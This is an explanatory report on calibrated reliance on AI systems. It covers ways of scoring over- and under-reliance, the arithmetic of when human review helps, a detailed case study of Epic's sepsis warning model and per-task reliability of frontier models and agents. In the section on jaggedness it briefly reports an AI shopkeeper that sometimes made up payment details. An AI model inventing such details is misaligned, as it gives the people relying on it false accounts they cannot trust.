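# Calibrated reliance on AI systems: where a model can be trusted, where it fails and when its work needs independent review

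## What calibrated reliance is and how it is measured

Calibrated reliance on an AI system means relying on it in proportion to how likely it is to be right on the kind of case at hand. A doctor does this by accepting a program's readings of ordinary X-rays, where it rarely errs, and studying the unusual ones unaided. A doctor who accepts every reading, or ignores every reading, probably does not. The problem arises wherever a machine supplies an answer and a person makes the final decision, including in medical diagnosis, lending, hiring, bail decisions and much of programming. Psychologists, computer scientists and economists study it, more often under the name "appropriate reliance".

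Over-reliance is accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring output that is right. Under-reliance is easier to miss because a good recommendation that nobody followed often goes unrecorded. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how experiments measure reliance, found that the field concentrates on over-reliance and somewhat overlooks under-reliance.

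This worry predates modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them, and that a more advanced control system can make the operator's contribution more crucial. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator in charge of abnormal conditions. The operator then mostly monitors the system, but has to take over when it fails.

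Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the two failures the names still used for them, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can lead to lapses in monitoring or to biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, described both as frequent among operators. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gave examples of both. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefits. Lee and See recommended aiming for trust that matches what the automation can do, rather than simply more trust.

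A common cause of misuse is automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. NIST, the US standards institute, would class it as a human cognitive bias. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a study of explainable AI, divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where a person misses something critical because the system did not flag it. Over-reliance is an outcome, however, and it can have causes other than automation bias. A person can also check a wrong answer carefully, miss the fault and accept it, and telling that person to be more vigilant would do little good.

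### Trust is not reliance

Most of this literature follows Lee and See in treating trust as an attitude. A person who trusts an agent expects it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability. Reliance is how the person then acts on the output, by following, checking or overriding it.

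Trust and reliance do not always go together. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still seems the best option. Someone may also trust an adviser in general but decide that a particular piece of advice is mistaken. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

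In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on the AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425. Self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, a real relationship but far too weak to predict what a given person will do with the AI's next answer.

Another weakness of self-reports is that people may not hold separate views on the things they are asked about. Ventura and colleagues showed 418 people in the UK fifteen AI assessments of skin lesions and asked them to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Correlations between the three ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, so participants barely told them apart. The ratings also didn't move closer to the system's real performance as people worked through the cases. Participants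 had little to learn from, because they saw only fifteen cases and never saw the correct diagnoses, but many real users are in the same position.

Trust is still relevant, but a company survey showing that staff trust a new tool is weak evidence of how they use it and no evidence of whether they use it well. Usage figures don't show whether staff use the tool well either. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experimental economics, points out that nobody can infer calibration from use or acceptance alone; behaviour has to be compared with evidence of how good the system is.

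### Scoring reliance

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. When the two match, researchers learn little about reliance, because the person might have given the same final answer without any advice.

When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question with a known correct answer (the ground truth), exactly one of them is right, so there are four possible outcomes. If the AI is right, the person either switches to its answer (correct AI reliance) or keeps their own wrong answer (under-reliance). If the person is right, they either keep their answer (correct self-reliance) or switch to the AI's wrong one (over-reliance).

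Schemmer and colleagues define two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, among those where the person began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their original answer, among those where the person began right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always knew whether to trust their own answer or the AI's would score 100% on both.

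Real people score well below that. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a classifier. Its normal accuracy was 86%, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. Participants who saw only the classifier's verdict switched to it in 29.6% of the cases where they should have, and kept their own answer in 71.9% of the cases where they should have. In a second group, which also saw the words that had most influenced the verdict, the figures were 38.9% and 69.5%. The increase in correct switching was barely statistically significant, and the small decrease in correctly keeping their own answer could easily be due to chance.

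Judging a change like that requires both ratios, because an intervention can improve one at the expense of the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people better at accepting correct advice than feature-based explanations did, but worse at resisting incorrect advice than no explanation at all. A single combined score can hide this kind of trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, and there was no sign that they had become better at telling right advice from wrong. When the AI is usually right, people can raise such a score just by following it a little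 more often, whether or not its advice is correct.

How often a person agrees with the AI is an even worse measure. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right on seven and the person follows it on seven. If the person overrides the AI's three errors, all ten final answers are right. If the person instead overrides three of its correct answers, those three become wrong and the AI's three errors remain, so only four of the ten are right. When the agreement rate and the AI's accuracy are both 70%, the accuracy of the final decisions can therefore range from 40% to 100%. A person who chose the three overrides at random would average 58%, which is worse than the 70% from always following the AI.

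Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this into a way of finding out what kind of mistake people are making. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer, given that it differs from the person's own. Then they compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers and always picks the one more likely to be right. The comparison uses four scores:

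- *R₀*, the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better
- *R*, the score of the ideal decision-maker
- *Rₘ*, the score of an ideal decision-maker forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does
- *B*, the score of the real person

Combining human and AI could add at most *R* − *R₀*. Guo and colleagues express two kinds of loss as fractions of this amount. Reliance loss, (*R* − *Rₘ*)/(*R* − *R₀*), comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss, (*Rₘ* − *B*)/(*R* − *R₀*), comes from following it on the wrong cases.

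Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases. The AI is right on 60 and the person on the other 40, and a good enough judge could tell which are which. The person follows the AI 60 times, but the AI is right in only 50 of those cases. That gives 80 correct answers, compared with 60 from always following the AI and 100 for the ideal judge. Reliance loss is zero because the person followed the AI the right number of times. Discrimination loss is 20 out of a possible 40, so the partnership achieved only half of its possible improvement over always following the AI.

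This distinction changes how one interprets experiments. Bansal and colleagues tested people on questions from the US law school admission test, with help from an AI roughly as accurate as humans, and suspected that explanations did not help because people over-relied on the AI. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people did follow the AI somewhat more often than was ideal, but that this barely reduced their performance. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Warning people to trust the AI less would not have addressed this, because they needed help seeing where it was likely to fail.

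Guo and colleagues also make a fair objection to defining good reliance as following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Someone who accepts an answer that has a 98% chance of being right has decided sensibly, even if the answer turns out to be wrong. Under the case-by-case definition, that is still over-reliance, but Guo and colleagues use the term for a level of reliance above the ideal one. Calibrated reliance therefore depends on how a person treats a whole kind of case, and even perfectly calibrated people will accept some wrong answers.

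### How far the measures differ

Anyone comparing studies has to look closely at what each one counted. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and found three rival schemes among them. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which ignores the person's first answer and looks only at whether the final answer follows good advice and rejects bad. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, the appropriateness view. Two used the dominance view, which asks whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. The schemes label the same events like this:

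| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not scored | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | not scored | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
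| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not scored | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not scored | beneficial reliance |

The fourth row is the oddest, because the dominance scheme counts replacing a wrong answer with a right one as a form of over-reliance, even though that is the whole purpose of advice. The top row matters more in practice. If the person and the AI independently make the same mistake, the traditional scheme counts it as over-reliance, although the AI may have changed nothing.

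Studies that count the same event can still divide by different totals. Suppose a person and an AI disagree 100 times. The person is right in 20 of those cases but gives way to the AI in 10 of the 20. The review's formula for over-reliance divides by all 100 disagreements and gives 10%. Schemmer and colleagues' ratio uses only the 20 cases where the person was right, which puts the failure rate at 50%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares them directly will draw a false conclusion.

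The experiments also share some limits. Twenty of the 22 used novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Nearly all asked participants for a first answer before showing them the advice. The scoring requires this, but Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions include no such step, and that people may anchor on their first guess. Asking for a first answer is also an intervention in itself, known as cognitive forcing, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the few that seem to improve reliance. People in these experiments may therefore be relying on AI more appropriately than they would at work.

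Finally, the scoring needs a correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that there may not be one for personal or moral advice. Text from a generative model can also be partly right, or right for one reader and useless to another. Raees and Papangelis consider measures for this kind of output badly underdeveloped.

### When review is worth it

The same bookkeeping gives a rule for deciding when a person should check an AI's work. Let *p* be the system's accuracy on a kind of case, *d* the chance that a reviewer corrects an error, and *f* the chance that a reviewer spoils a right answer. On average, review then adds

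(1 − *p*)*d* − *pf*

correct answers per case. The system errs on a fraction 1 − *p* of cases and the reviewer repairs a share *d* of those; it is right on a fraction *p* and the reviewer damages a share *f*. This is Schoeffer and colleagues' accounting in another form, since for them the gain over the AI alone equals correct overrides minus wrong ones.

The gain is zero when *p* = *d*/(*d* + *f*). If the system is more accurate than that, review lowers accuracy. Below that point, review raises accuracy, and whether the gain justifies the reviewer's time depends on how much harm each error does.

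In an invented example, an AI system handles 1,000 cases. It gets 98% of the 900 routine cases right and 70% of the 100 unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 95.2%, but the unusual cases account for 30 of its 48 errors. A reviewer corrects 60% of the system's errors and changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones.

| Cases reviewed | System right | System wrong | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
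|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 routine | 882 | 18 | 10.8 | 26.5 | −15.7 |
| 100 unusual | 70 | 30 | 18.0 | 2.1 | +15.9 |
| All 1,000 | 952 | 48 | 28.8 | 28.6 | +0.2 |

Reviewing all 1,000 cases gains only about 0.2 correct answers, because the net loss on routine cases cancels almost all the net gain on unusual ones. Reviewing only the unusual cases, a tenth of the total, gains about 16 and raises overall accuracy to 96.8%. At this rate of spoiling correct answers, even a reviewer who caught every error in the routine cases would do net harm, correcting 18 answers and spoiling 26.5. On the unusual cases, a reviewer who caught only 8% of the errors would still do a little good.

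Accuracy weights all errors equally, though they are seldom equally harmful. If leaving an error in place does more than about two and a half times the harm of changing a right answer to a wrong one, reviewing the routine cases reduces total harm even though it lowers accuracy. A hospital might reasonably accept several needless follow-up scans for each tumour it would otherwise have missed.

A reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and changes only 3% of right answers to wrong ones is also rather good. Schemmer and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. In the condition without explanations, participants began with the right answer 55.5% of the time. If that rate was the same whether the classifier was right or wrong, they would have corrected about 40% of its errors and changed about 31% of its right answers to wrong ones. Reviewers like that help only if the system is less than about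 56% accurate. If they behaved the same way when checking the same classifier at its normal 86% accuracy, the result would be a net loss of about 21 correct answers in every 100. These were lay people on a task that humans do badly, so nobody should apply the figures to radiologists, but they do show that a human check can make results much worse.

The example also holds *d* and *f* fixed, but in practice they vary. Parasuraman and Riley listed reliability among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation, so a reviewer who sees one error in fifty cases may be less alert than one who sees three in ten. The correction rate also depends on the reviewer not sharing the system's blind spots. Independent review, meaning a check whose errors are not tied to those of the system or person under review, can keep that rate high, whereas a second copy of the same model may repeat the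 mistake. The measured accuracies stay valid only while new cases resemble those used to measure them. A difference between the two sets of cases is called distribution shift.

The example's most important assumption is that someone can tell which cases are unusual before knowing which answers are wrong, which is not always possible. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn, from random ones, which do not. If all the errors are random, people cannot tell which cases to trust the system on, and the best policy is to follow whichever is better on average, the human or the machine. If the errors have a pattern, someone still has to find it, whether from test results broken down by type of case, from experience with known outcomes, or from the system's stated confidence, provided that this confidence matches how often the system is right.

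Sorting can be useful even when it is imperfect. Suppose the reviewer still checks 100 cases, but the sorting is poor and only 60 of them are unusual, while 40 are routine. The gain falls from about 16 correct answers to about 9. If the 100 cases were picked at random, the gain would be about 0.02.

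## A sepsis warning system tested outside the company that built it

In sepsis, the body reacts to an infection so severely that organs begin to fail. About a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague and doctors miss cases. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use electronic records from Epic Systems, which released a sepsis warning system in 2018. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the Epic Sepsis Model uses each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital sets.

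Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Those customers' evidence of its accuracy came from Epic's internal documents and some results that Epic had reported jointly with other health systems.

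### The 2021 test

That year Wong, Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. It was both an external validation, which tests a model on patients from hospitals that did not supply its data, and a local validation, which tests it on patients of the hospital that uses it. The team examined 38,455 hospitalisations of nearly 28,000 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a hospitalisation as sepsis if the patient met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or had a diagnosis code along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By that definition, 2,552 hospitalisations (6.6%) involved sepsis.

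Researchers usually evaluate such models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

The hospital sent alerts at a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. At that threshold, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and did not flag 83% of those without it (its specificity). It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations, and only 12% of those alerts were correct.

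In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh traced the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated. The company had measured how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, so its results are of little help to a hospital worried about cases its clinicians miss.

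### From sensitivity to true alerts

A specificity of 83% sounds respectable, so it may seem odd that 88% of the alerts were false. The reason is that patients without sepsis greatly outnumber those with it. If a share *π* of patients have sepsis (the prevalence), the share of alerts that are true is

sensitivity × *π* / [sensitivity × *π* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *π*)].

Of 1,000 Michigan hospitalisations, 66 involved sepsis, and the model flagged about 22 of them. It also flagged 17% of the other 934, or about 159, so about 22 of its 181 alerts were correct. The next table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to wards where sepsis is rarer or more common.

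| Patients with sepsis | True alerts per 1,000 patients | False alerts per 1,000 patients | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 | 168.3 | 1.9% |
| 3% | 9.9 | 164.9 | 5.7% |
| 6.6% (Michigan) | 21.8 | 158.8 | 12.1% |
| 12% | 39.6 | 149.6 | 20.9% |

The number of alerts would hardly change, so staff on the ward where 1% of patients have sepsis would do almost as much work as those at Michigan. They would examine 52 flagged patients for each case they found, compared with 8 at Michigan. Staff at Michigan also could learn little from the absence of an alert, because about 95% of unflagged patients did not have sepsis, compared with 93% of all patients.

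Prevalence explains much of the difference between two studies of the same hospital. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. The alert threshold was the same as in the 2021 study and the AUROC was almost the same, but 8% of alerts were true. At that prevalence, the formula gives 9% when used with the 2021 sensitivity and specificity.

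But a model's sensitivity and specificity can also change from one group to another. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a later version of the model at three hospitals near Boston. Sepsis occurred in 0.7% of hospitalisations in the youngest group, under 34, and 7.0% in the oldest, over 69. If the model had been equally sensitive and specific at all ages, about 3% of alerts would have been true in the youngest group and 27% in the oldest. The actual figures were 22.9% and 13.7%, so prevalence alone would have misled a hospital about which group's alerts were more likely to be true. Specificity was 99.2% in the youngest group but only 67.8% in the oldest, probably because older patients more often have abnormal readings for other reasons.

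### Alerts that followed the doctors

Kamran and colleagues also asked whether the model's warnings came early enough to be useful. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Finally, they dropped every score that came after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since these orders are signs that somebody already suspected sepsis. The AUROC was then 0.47, no better than guessing. The model had flagged 20% of sepsis patients by that point, and 5% of its alerts were correct. Since 4.9% of all hospitalisations involved sepsis, an alert at that stage gave a doctor essentially no new information.

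The likely cause is label leakage, in which a model's inputs contain traces of the answer it is supposed to predict. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported that Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected some of the data encoded clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. For example, an order for a blood culture predicts sepsis because doctors order one when they suspect it. Part of the fall in accuracy may instead occur because the record contains less information early in a stay, but either cause makes the model less useful for early warning.

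Timing was also a problem in two county emergency departments. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied the model's first version there and found a median warning time of zero minutes (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*).

Leakage can also mislead the person relying on the model. A doctor who orders a blood culture and then sees an alert may take it for an independent second opinion, although it partly reflects the doctor's own order. The doctor may then become more confident without having learned anything new.

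### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic objected that the 2021 study had ignored the tuning hospitals must do before using the model. It said the threshold was low, which suited a rapid response team trying to catch as many possible cases as it could, and that a higher one would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see the full formula and its accuracy figures.

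A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of sepsis patients it already missed. Changing the threshold also would not change the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. The weak performance was not unique to Michigan. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results from three studies of the original model and got an AUROC of 0.65, well below Epic's range.

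In a statement quoted by TechTarget, Epic argued more persuasively that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis, triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics. They made up 7% of the sepsis cases, and an alert might have saved some of their lives. There was about one such patient for every 38 hospitalisations the model flagged. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on how much work each check takes and whether staff keep responding after dozens of false alarms.

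In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees and can be trained on a hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned it locally. They defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which combine suspected infection with worsening organ function. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases.

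| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Threshold needed | AUROC | Share of alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version is a real improvement on the original model, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients and produced alerts that were true only 7% to 14% of the time. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, the new version's AUROCs were 0.80 to 0.90. Still, at least 74% of its alerts were false at every site, and a threshold copied from one hospital to another could work badly. If Michigan adopted MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

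Other recent tests found broadly similar results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3 from a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. The copy ran silently so that its scores could not influence care. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital, which found AUROCs of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old.

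Dutta and colleagues concluded that accuracy did not fall significantly when they counted only predictions from before clinicians recognised sepsis. That conclusion seems slightly too favourable, because excluding scores that followed a lactate test lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 to 0.75, although excluding those that followed an order for blood cultures or antibiotics made little difference. An AUROC of 0.75 is still far better than the first version's 0.47.

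These studies do not establish how much of the improvement came from local training. Tuttle and colleagues tested the new version without local training and found an AUROC of 0.86, within the range of the locally trained copies. This does not show that local training is useless, because their patients and methods differed from those of the other studies. None of the studies compared copies with and without local training on the same patients.

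Tuttle and colleagues also showed how much the result depends on which scores are counted. The AUROC of 0.86 came from one score per hospitalisation, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the highest in the entire stay for everyone else. But staff receive alerts in real time, without knowing who will later develop sepsis. When the researchers tested hour by hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62. There were 24 false alerts for each true one, compared with 6 in the first analysis. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common remedy for alert fatigue, lowered the AUROC to 0.53, perhaps because an early false alert could suppress a later, useful one.

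The score per hospitalisation is reasonable for a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, but a hospital that plans to interrupt nurses with alerts should use the hourly figures.

Even a good early warning may come too late, because *Sepsis-3* onset is a point in the records, not the moment at which a doctor would ideally act. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before onset. Across the four health systems, the median warning came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before onset.

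There is little evidence on whether the model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues could cite only one study suggesting that it improved outcomes. In that before-and-after comparison of the original version, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. But the study identified patients from billing codes, and a hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers its sepsis death rate even if treatment doesn't improve.

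In August 2025 Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the weaker first version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second.

### Why reliability changes

These results show several forms of distribution shift, most obviously a change of patients. In 2023 researchers compared the original model's performance at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters, and found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may simply be harder to detect in people who are already very ill.

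Performance also varies between departments within the same institution. At Mass General Brigham, the new version's AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The clinical variables associated with sepsis can differ too. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that 95.1% of the variables examined were associated with sepsis in one institution's emergency department, but only 37.7% in its intensive care unit.

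Hospitals also differ in how quickly they get blood count results. Epic advises against using the second version's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30.1% at Michigan. The AUROCs in the table leave out those patients, though doctors still have to treat them.

Changing the definition of an outcome can change a model's measured accuracy even if the model and the patients stay the same. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition behind Medicare's quality reporting and 0.85 for the CDC's surveillance definition. The Medicare definition had the highest AUROC but the fewest cases, so a smaller share of alerts were correct than under Sepsis-3. Definitions also get replaced, and accuracy figures based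 on older criteria may not carry over. Northwestern University's *AI models predict sepsis in children, enable preemptive care* (2025), for example, describes models built around new criteria for sepsis in children.

Drift is distribution shift over time, and it can be sudden. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of inpatients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the increase made sense, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. But Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there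 were too many.

A model can alter the data that researchers use to grade it. Under Sepsis-3, a suspected infection counts only if clinicians order both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them for a doubtful case, that case may be recorded as sepsis and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledged in their 2026 study that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates at the four health systems had not risen noticeably. The definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, the people a warning system should help doctors find.

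### What a reliability map records

A hospital deciding when to rely on the model therefore needs something like a map, with separate results for each kind of case and enough detail to show where they apply. NIST's guidance similarly asks organisations to document a system's limits. The formula for when review is worthwhile is useless without such figures. Dutta and colleagues' results can fill in most of an entry for Mass General Brigham:

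| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Second version, trained on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023; alert threshold of 9 |
| Population | Adults who came through the emergency department or by direct admission, with some exclusions, such as direct psychiatric admissions |
| Site | Nine hospitals: two academic, five community and two small critical access hospitals |
| Period | 17 March to 31 August 2024 |
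| Subgroup | AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care, for sepsis within eight hours |
| Outcome definition | Sepsis-3 |
| Error type | Misses 17.6% of sepsis cases; flags 19.3% of patients without sepsis; 88.6% of alerts are false |
| Last test | Data end in August 2024 |

The two types of error should be recorded separately because a missed case can kill a patient, while a false alert takes up staff time and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Both kinds of harm also depend on how doctors respond to wrong advice, which no test of the model alone can measure.

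The last date should be that of the newest data, not of publication. Dutta and colleagues published in April 2026, when their data were already 19 months old. They found no drift during the study, which is reassuring about five and a half months in 2024 but is weak evidence of how the system performs now. A hospital should test again after a change in its patients, its records, the definition of sepsis or the software, and at regular intervals in case it misses such a change.

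A guide to where a model can be trusted should also show where it hasn't been adequately tested. Of 1,397 patients admitted through obstetrics at Mass General Brigham, one met the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis and one met the CDC's. The model's AUROC was 0.80 for the first definition and 0.04 for the second, but one case is too few to measure performance under either, so staff on that ward should treat the model as untested.

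## Frontier models measured task by task

A hospital can test a sepsis model on its own patients because the model is used for only one task. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are used for many, and a company may use the same one to draft contracts and debug software. Anyone mapping the reliability of such a model therefore has to start by deciding which kinds of task to test.

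A model's ability on one task is an unreliable guide to its ability on another. A person who can do graduate-level physics can usually run a small shop without making up payment details, but Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an AI shopkeeper, used by Anthropic's employees, that sometimes made them up. It also sold metal objects at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. Researchers call such uneven ability "jagged", a word Toner traces to a study co-written by Ethan Mollick. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a "jaggedness profile" for each model, since a model can match experts on hard problems and fail at things most people find simple.

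A single overall score hides how a model's ability varies by subject. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167, so a programmer choosing by overall score would have picked the weaker model for programming.

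### How often OpenAI's agents finish the job

OpenAI has estimated how often agents, models that carry out many steps with tools such as a code editor, complete tasks from its own researchers without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

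Success depended more on the kind of task than on its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents working unaided succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

These figures are estimates that depend on OpenAI's method. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026), an earlier report in the series, explains the original version. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome and left out those with uncertain results. It updated the method for the November comparison, so some details may have changed.

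Leaving out uncertain cases can change a success rate substantially. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, and the classifier can judge only 60 of them and counts 30 as successes. The reported rate is 50%, but the rate over all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Many of the unjudged tasks are probably open-ended, and if agents do worse on those, the true rate is below 50%. An AI classifier is also doubtful as independent review, since it may miss the same errors as the agent. OpenAI acknowledges that such measures are complex to develop and validate.

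The researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices change. In an invented example, agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers give them nine easy tasks for every hard one. The overall success rate is 56%. Later the agents improve to 70% and 30%, so the researchers make half of the tasks hard. The overall rate falls to 50%, even though the agents have improved at both kinds of task. A shift towards easier tasks would raise the overall rate even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI cautioned that changes in delegation could have affected its results, so the rise from 23% to 46% can't be read as a doubling of ability.

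The agents may have completed some of the other 54% of tasks with help. In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

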